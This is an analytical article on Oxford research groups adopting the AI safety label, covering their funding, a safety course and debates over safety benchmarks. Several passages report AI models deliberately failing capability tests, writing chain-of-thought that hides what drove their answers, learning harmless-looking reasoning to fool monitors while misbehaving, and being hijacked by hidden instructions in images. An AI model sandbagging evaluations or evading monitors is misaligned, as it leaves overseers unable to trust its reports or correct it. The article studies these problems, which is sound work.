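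The ability that concerns Osborne most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. People might then have too little time to oversee each new system. Torr's group has a different attitude to a related technology, "AI Scientists" that would form hypotheses and run experiments with minimal human supervision. The group describes them in the AI for science half of its homepage and says that prototypes have already discovered new algorithms.

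This kind of inference could fail if a model detects that it is being tested. If a model with the ability deliberately fails nine times out of ten, it passes as often as a model without it, and the evaluator's estimate stays at 20% after any number of tests. Osborne acknowledges the problem and asks whether test results can reveal a system's behaviour in use "even in principle".

The calculation also needs numbers that may be hard to estimate. The 80% and 10% in the example are invented, and a real evaluator may be testing for an ability that no earlier model had. People who start with different beliefs may also still disagree afterwards. After one pass, a sceptic who began at 1% reaches only 7%, while someone who began at 50% reaches 89%. They can at least use Bayesian inference to work out how much more evidence they would need to agree, which they can't do with a benchmark score.

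Osborne had already worked on the mathematics this requires, which is active learning for choosing measurements and changepoint detection for spotting when an old claim has failed. AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, which starts in October 2026, is also for this kind of work. It is a joint post between an Oxford doctoral centre for autonomous machines and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Osborne and Robert Trager, who co-direct the initiative, will supervise it.

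### Barez's lab and course

Barez co-founded AI Safety Hub Edinburgh before he led safety research in Torr's group, according to *Fazl Barez*, a biography at the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit. He now leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in the same department, according to his University of Oxford page, *Fazl Barez*, and is technical lead at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

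The lab was probably founded after mid-2025, because Barez's July 2025 paper on models' reasoning lists his affiliations as only "Oxford" and a company, while the November 2026 version names the lab. He has kept working with the older groups. In 2025 he published *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, on making trained models lose dangerous knowledge, with Adel Bibi, Torr, Gal, Sören Mindermann and others.

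That October, Barez taught a five-day course and opened its morning lectures to all Oxford students (Barez, 2025, *AI Safety and Alignment*). The afternoon labs were only for doctoral students at the centre for autonomous machines. To pass, these students had to attend the labs and write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail.

| Day | Lectures | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The alignment problem; models that deceive people or hide their abilities | Agents in grid worlds that exploit or misunderstand their goals |
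| Tuesday | Training models on human feedback; evaluation and oversight | Two of these training methods |
| Wednesday | How networks work internally; monitoring | Replacing parts of a language model's internal activity to see what they do |
| Thursday | Governance, economics and security | Policy exercise |

On Friday the guest speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Trager, and Neel Nanda and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind.

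Monday's lab resembles the lava maps that Zac Kenton, Gal and Owain Evans used in 2019. But the syllabus lists neither uncertainty estimation nor formal verification, from which much of Oxford's safety work had grown. Students in an engineering building were now learning material closer to what people at FHI worried about.

### *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. People often treat it as a record of how the model reached the answer. In July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Bibi, Trager and Bengio, argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that this text can mislead readers and is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. They revised the paper in November 2026 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

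Their example is a model that calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the long side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides, and answers 30 cm. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for counting this text as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: each step affects the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still answers 30, that step was irrelevant.
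- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning. If the prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies 32 without mentioning it, the other steps did not produce the answer.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause, though it can leave out minor calculations.
- Soundness: the steps follow the right standards, such as those of logic.

The soundness condition is awkward because Barez and colleagues accept that a model may reason badly, in which case a faithful explanation would include the mistakes. They still call the four conditions "jointly necessary", though their argument mostly relies on the other three.

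The evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. In one, the correct answer to every multiple-choice example was in the same position. Models began to favour that position, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

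Models can also reach the right answer by a method they do not describe. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it partly used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits. Other models have written down a wrong intermediate result, such as a long side of 16 cm, and then used the correct 13 cm without mentioning the change.

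Barez and colleagues suspect that the design of the networks is part of the cause. A language model does many calculations at once and may reach the same answer by several routes, while text presents one step after another. They admit that much of the evidence for this explanation comes from small models.

To find out how many researchers rely on chains of thought, they had GPT-4o classify extracts from 1,000 papers released between April 2024 and June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. This was true of 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, and 3 of 13 on law and finance. These groups are too small for precise comparisons, and GPT-4o was given at most 12,000 characters of extracts from each paper. The 2025 version had reported an overall share of about 25%.

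One of their hypothetical failures involves a self-driving car, the subject of the 2017 paper by McAllister, Gal and others. The car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a road sign, and the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text then look for the fault in the wrong place.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. At least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered even though it did not mention the hint.

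They also asked the models for many explanations and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. If *c* of *n* explanations mention it, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations, while the others stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

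The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation has a one in eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or 88%. A doctor who reads one explanation would miss the hint seven times out of eight. The test with three dots is a stronger reply because it shows that some of the text affects the answer.

In the 2026 version, Barez and colleagues answer that "any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk". This argument supports their advice to check chains of thought before relying on them, but not any particular estimate of how often chains of thought are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they also want several kinds of test.

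Another reply is that a safety monitor does not need a complete explanation. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out its steps, and a plan to do harm could then appear in the text. Barez and colleagues have moved towards this view. In 2025 they recommended that people keep using chains of thought for communication, and in 2026 they recommended using them for monitoring too. But they warn that models trained to satisfy a monitor have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

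### Money that went directly to the groups

Before 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants for AI work at Oxford mostly went elsewhere in the university. In 2024 it gave $622,167 for a project led by Jakob Foerster to test whether language models can reproduce scientific results, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — LLM Research Replication* (2024). Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — AI Cybersecurity Project* records another grant of $264,666 to the Blavatnik School of Government for work on protecting AI systems from theft.

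The largest recent grant went to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.4 million over four years for technical research, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The money supports students, postdocs and visiting academics. The grant came after Osborne's 2022 paper on existential risk and after Barez had begun to lead safety research in Torr's group, so it cannot have prompted either of them to take up AI safety, though it may have helped them build a programme around the subject.

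Bibi and Torr received about $260,000 from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, in December 2025. Their project on pictures that contain hidden instructions for AI agents runs until June 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. Attacks developed on one model often fail on others, which for now largely protects companies' closed systems. Bibi and Torr want to know whether this failure is a temporary limit of the attacks or something more fundamental. Much of the money pays for access to leading models.

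Gal and Li's grant is for a defence. Coefficient Giving awarded them $371,000 for work from March 2026 to July 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. They use adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. In the version they want to improve, the attack changes the numbers inside the model instead of the words of a prompt. If *h* is the model's internal state, *δ* the change and *L* a measure of how badly the model behaves, training looks for weights *w* that achieve

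min over *w* of [max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*w*, *h* + *δ*)].

It is meant to make the worst case within a certain distance as mild as possible. However, *h* + *δ* may be a state that no real prompt could produce, and training on such states can make a model refuse harmless requests. Li and Gal plan to search only "reachable" states, but to look beyond those produced by small variations on known harmful prompts.

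Gal had written about AI safety ten years before this grant, but OATML's job advert with "AI Safety" in its title appeared five months after the funding began. The grant pays for research staff, and Gal and Li are also the supervisors named in the advert, so the grant may have paid for the job. In this case, philanthropic money could have affected the advert's wording.

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, also pays for safety research in Torr's group. Oxford advertised a one-year postdoc, with applications closing on 10 July 2026, to study attacks on language model agents and ways to certify that the agents are safe. The funding for the post probably comes from a KAUST grant to Bibi that Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*.

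| Funder | Recipients | Purpose | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Technical AI governance | Osborne's and Barez's safety work |
| Coefficient Giving | Bibi and Torr | Hidden attacks on agents | Torr's use of "safety", by 2023; the homepage wording may be later |
| Coefficient Giving | Li and Gal | Resistance to jailbreaks | Gal's use of "AI safety", by 2016; the job title is later |
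| KAUST | Torr's group | Safety of agents | Torr's use of "safety", by 2023 |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offers a more direct incentive to adopt its vocabulary. On its *AI Existential Safety Community* page, it invites professors who want "free funding" for students or postdocs working on existential safety to apply for membership. Other researchers can apply for travel money. An older copy of the membership list includes Abate and Osborne among the professors, and Barez, Michael Cohen and Lorenz Kuhn, who led the first paper on semantic entropy, among the researchers. Torr is not on that copy, so he joined later. Membership means they were willing to be publicly associated with AI safety in the narrow sense, though it does not show that FLI paid any of them.

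The list also suggests that Oxford's verification researchers differ in how they present themselves. It includes Abate but not Kwiatkowska, even though she helped write the 2017 paper that called AI safety an important problem. Longterm Wiki describes Abate as a leader of a government-funded project called "Safe AI ageNTs", although the wiki's own check could not confirm the title.

Torr's best-known recent award, a 2025 fellowship from the US philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, was for a project outside AI safety. His "AI Historian" project at the University of Oxford will use texts, maps and archaeological data to test explanations of how societies last. Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* quotes him calling it "my dream project". The other Oxford fellow that year, Christian Schroeder de Witt, works on AI safety and security.

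## Whether the research changed or only its name

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty estimation and robustness count as AI safety. If they do, Gal, Kwiatkowska and Torr were already doing safety research in 2017, and the later label was only a more accurate description of it. Otherwise, their groups needed new research to justify the label.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe several ways to define the field. Some people count only work on catastrophes from future systems, which leaves out nearly everything Oxford's machine learning groups did before 2022. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which studies how aircraft and power stations fail. This view includes distribution shift, adversarial robustness and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), but excludes Bostrom's theoretical arguments.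 Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broader definition that counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Because this definition depends on a project's purpose, a group could move into AI safety without any new mathematics.

Their examples of both usages include work by Oxford researchers. They quote the CSET overview that Tim Rudner of OATML wrote with Helen Toner for the broad usage, and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, to which Abate contributed, for the catastrophic one.

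### Safety scores and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that people could present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's purpose, so in *Safetywashing* they checked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. The score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests whose results rise and fall together, and it captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings of the same models and runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard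 set of photographs, as the capability score.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, language models | Predictions are accurate and well calibrated | 0.96 |
| RMS calibration error, language models | Confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-A | The model recognises unaltered but difficult photographs | 0.98 |
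| Projected gradient descent | The model resists small, deliberate changes to pixels | −0.42 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists tricks that seek harmful help | −0.31 |
| WMDP, biology | The model knows little about risky biology | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. For calibration, the result depended on the formula. Let *c* be a model's stated confidence and *a* the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Then

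Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first term measures calibration, and RMS calibration error is its square root. Suppose one model is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, while another is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and about 0.05, where lower is better. A company could train a more accurate model and report its lower Brier score as better calibration.

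Gal and Ghahramani had evaluated dropout with a similar mixed measure, the probability the method gave to the correct answers on held-out data. But they used it to compare methods on the same datasets, which is close to a use Ren and colleagues accept, comparing calibration techniques on a single model.

The results for robustness were also split. More accurate image models did much better on difficult natural photographs, but no better against deliberate changes to pixels, which Kwiatkowska's and Torr's groups had tried to rule out with proofs. By this test, Torr's group was working on a distinct safety problem years before it used the word. The results are less useful for judging Gal's original example, the cat on a website for dogs, because Ren and colleagues left out the closest category, anomaly detection, which had no well-established benchmark.

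In a forum discussion of the paper's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a reader called shash42 objected that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations can change, but called them a practical starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve.

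The choice of models can greatly affect the correlation between a safety measure and general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correctly recognised harmless behaviour by AI agents. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models.

A low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same ability usually rank models similarly, while those for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often do not. The benchmarks are not necessarily bad, since one safety concept may cover several properties.

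A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with general capabilities. A car that detects pedestrians more reliably hits fewer of them, even if every larger vision model is better at detecting them. Ren and colleagues can argue that developers will probably solve such problems anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. That advice is useful, but it doesn't show which research reduces harm.

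### Who belongs to the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) approached the question in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing published research. They searched two databases in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the research priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. They kept 383 of the 2,783 results.

Of the 383 papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data, corrupted images and unusual inputs. One of the most cited papers in that group is on detecting inputs unlike the training data. About a tenth of the 383 offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, typically for verification. Only a few dealt directly with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work engineers have long done on other technologies.

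The review's method favoured this conclusion. Its search terms covered words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness. It left out forum posts and most preprints, where people who worry about superintelligence often publish. But it included only papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. The review is therefore good evidence that work like Oxford's could count as safety research before 2023, but weaker evidence that the researchers thought of their field as AI safety.

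In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) answered the objection that fixes for present systems will not work on a superintelligent one by pointing to aircraft inspection, which also began with simple checks and became strict over decades of learning from failures. The comparison is reasonable for AI in cars and clinics, but it is less reassuring to people who fear extinction, because they doubt that anyone would be able to learn from the first failure.

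A follow-up by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 on AI ethics. This time the most common safety topic was system misspecification, which includes poor design choices and unreliable benchmarks. The difference from the earlier study does not show a trend, because the follow-up added many preprints and changed the categories. Words about catastrophe and words about out-of-distribution errors both distinguished the safety papers from the ethics papers, so the vocabularies of Bostrom and Gal now appear in the same literature.

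The collection draws on a list of organisations that includes FHI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and AISI. The list also covers some individual researchers, but neither OATML nor the Torr Vision Group is on it. So even in 2025, someone looking for AI safety groups might not have started with either.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a much narrower field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace it to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk. On their account, people drawn to these ideas formed one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community grows through online forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its donors also support academic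 groups.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed gave an example of how the money reaches outsiders. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. Some professors regarded the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". Such a professor could appear on a list of AI safety researchers without having changed any beliefs.

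This account fits Owain Evans and Sebastian Farquhar better than Gal, who used "AI safety" in his thesis to refer to more immediate risks. Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth, so their work should not be expected to explain every use of the term.

Many machine learning researchers also supported safety research under the broader definition. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68% wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The later survey defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. This definition may explain part of the rise, but the result still shows that a researcher could support "AI safety" before ChatGPT without accepting a theory about superintelligence.

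### Earlier and later projects at Oxford

Three pairs of projects show how much changed in practice.

| Earlier and later project | What stayed the same | Threat | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty; semantic entropy | Repeated runs, with disagreement as a warning | A wrong diagnosis or a crash; then false statements | Error bars and probability of correct answers; then how well the score separates right from wrong answers |
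| Certified classifiers; certified agents | Small changes to an image, and the aim of a proof | A changed label; then a hijacked computer | Properties proved within a time limit; not yet settled for agents |
| Bayesian optimisation; evaluation of AI systems | A belief that guides the next measurement | A wasted experiment; then an undetected dangerous ability | The best result found; then a justified claim about the system |

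Dropout uncertainty and semantic entropy are the most similar pair of methods, since both treat disagreement between a model's outputs as a warning of possible error. Semantic entropy, the later method, is still meant to catch unintended errors rather than attacks.

Semantic entropy would probably do well on Ren and colleagues' test, because it separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in small and large models. But they could reply that the problem may shrink as more capable models avoid more misconceptions. Either way, this pair is a poor example of relabelling, because the word "safety" became less prominent in the group's papers after it moved to language models.

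In the second pair, both attacks begin with small changes to an image, but a hijacked agent can do more harm than a wrong label. Success is also harder to define for agents, because Bibi and Torr first have to say what property an agent should satisfy, whereas Bunel, Torr and others could count the properties their program proved or disproved.

There is also no single accepted safety score for agents yet. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that the three benchmarks with enough data ranked the same 18 models quite differently. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

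Davies and Gal helped to write AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on it but the second-lowest score of the 18 models on a test of graduate-level science, so perhaps it was partly too weak to do the tasks. AgentHarm still seems to measure more than weakness, because after adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and those on a separate jailbreak test, though with a wide margin of error.

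Bayesian optimisation, a long-standing subject of Osborne's research, finds the best setting of something when each trial takes a lot of time or money. An engineer tuning a chemical process starts with a rough belief about how temperature affects the yield, tries the temperature that looks most worth trying, and updates the belief. Osborne's proposal for evaluating AI systems uses the same cycle. But the engineer wants the highest yield and can measure it, while the evaluator wants to know whether a dangerous ability exists and may get no direct confirmation until it causes harm. An AI system may also behave differently because someone is testing it, unlike a chemical process.

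### Research without a clear forerunner

Filtering dangerous biology out of training data has no obvious predecessor in these groups' earlier work. It succeeds when a model learns less about a subject, and it does not estimate uncertainty or prove anything about a network.

This reverses the usual relation between ability and safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in biology, with a correlation of −0.88, so ordinary progress in AI will not solve this problem. Even here, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues kept a habit of robustness researchers, who attack a classifier before they trust it. They judged their filter by attacking the models through retraining.

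However, Gal and Davies had only supporting roles in that project. Barez's research in Torr's group on how language models work internally is better evidence of a new subject at Oxford.

### The case for relabelling and the case for a real change

The best evidence for relabelling comes from Torr's group, where Jindong Gu moved from attacks on vision models to attacks on vision-language models. He used the same skills and much of the same technique, but the group began to call its subject AI safety.

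Ren and colleagues describe two ways university research can come to be called safety research. Researchers may describe their work as safety to appeal to funders, or people may accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it ("safety by association"). Gal's work for AISI and the "Systemic AI Safety" grant to Bibi and Torr created opportunities for both, but they don't prove that anyone exaggerated.

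Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, offers a parallel from outside Oxford. A 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explains why language researchers embraced one branch of the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The paper is quoted in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an undated article in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Saphra also says that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which gives a supervisor a reason to use the term even without a grant.

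But the work on safeguards was more than a change of name. A more accurate model makes a self-driving car safer, but it may make a successful jailbreak more dangerous. The teaching changed too, since the syllabus of Barez's 2025 course does not list the older subjects of uncertainty estimation and formal verification.

Gal was already calling his work AI safety when the research changed, so the change was not just relabelling. Osborne kept much of the mathematics but applied it to a different question.
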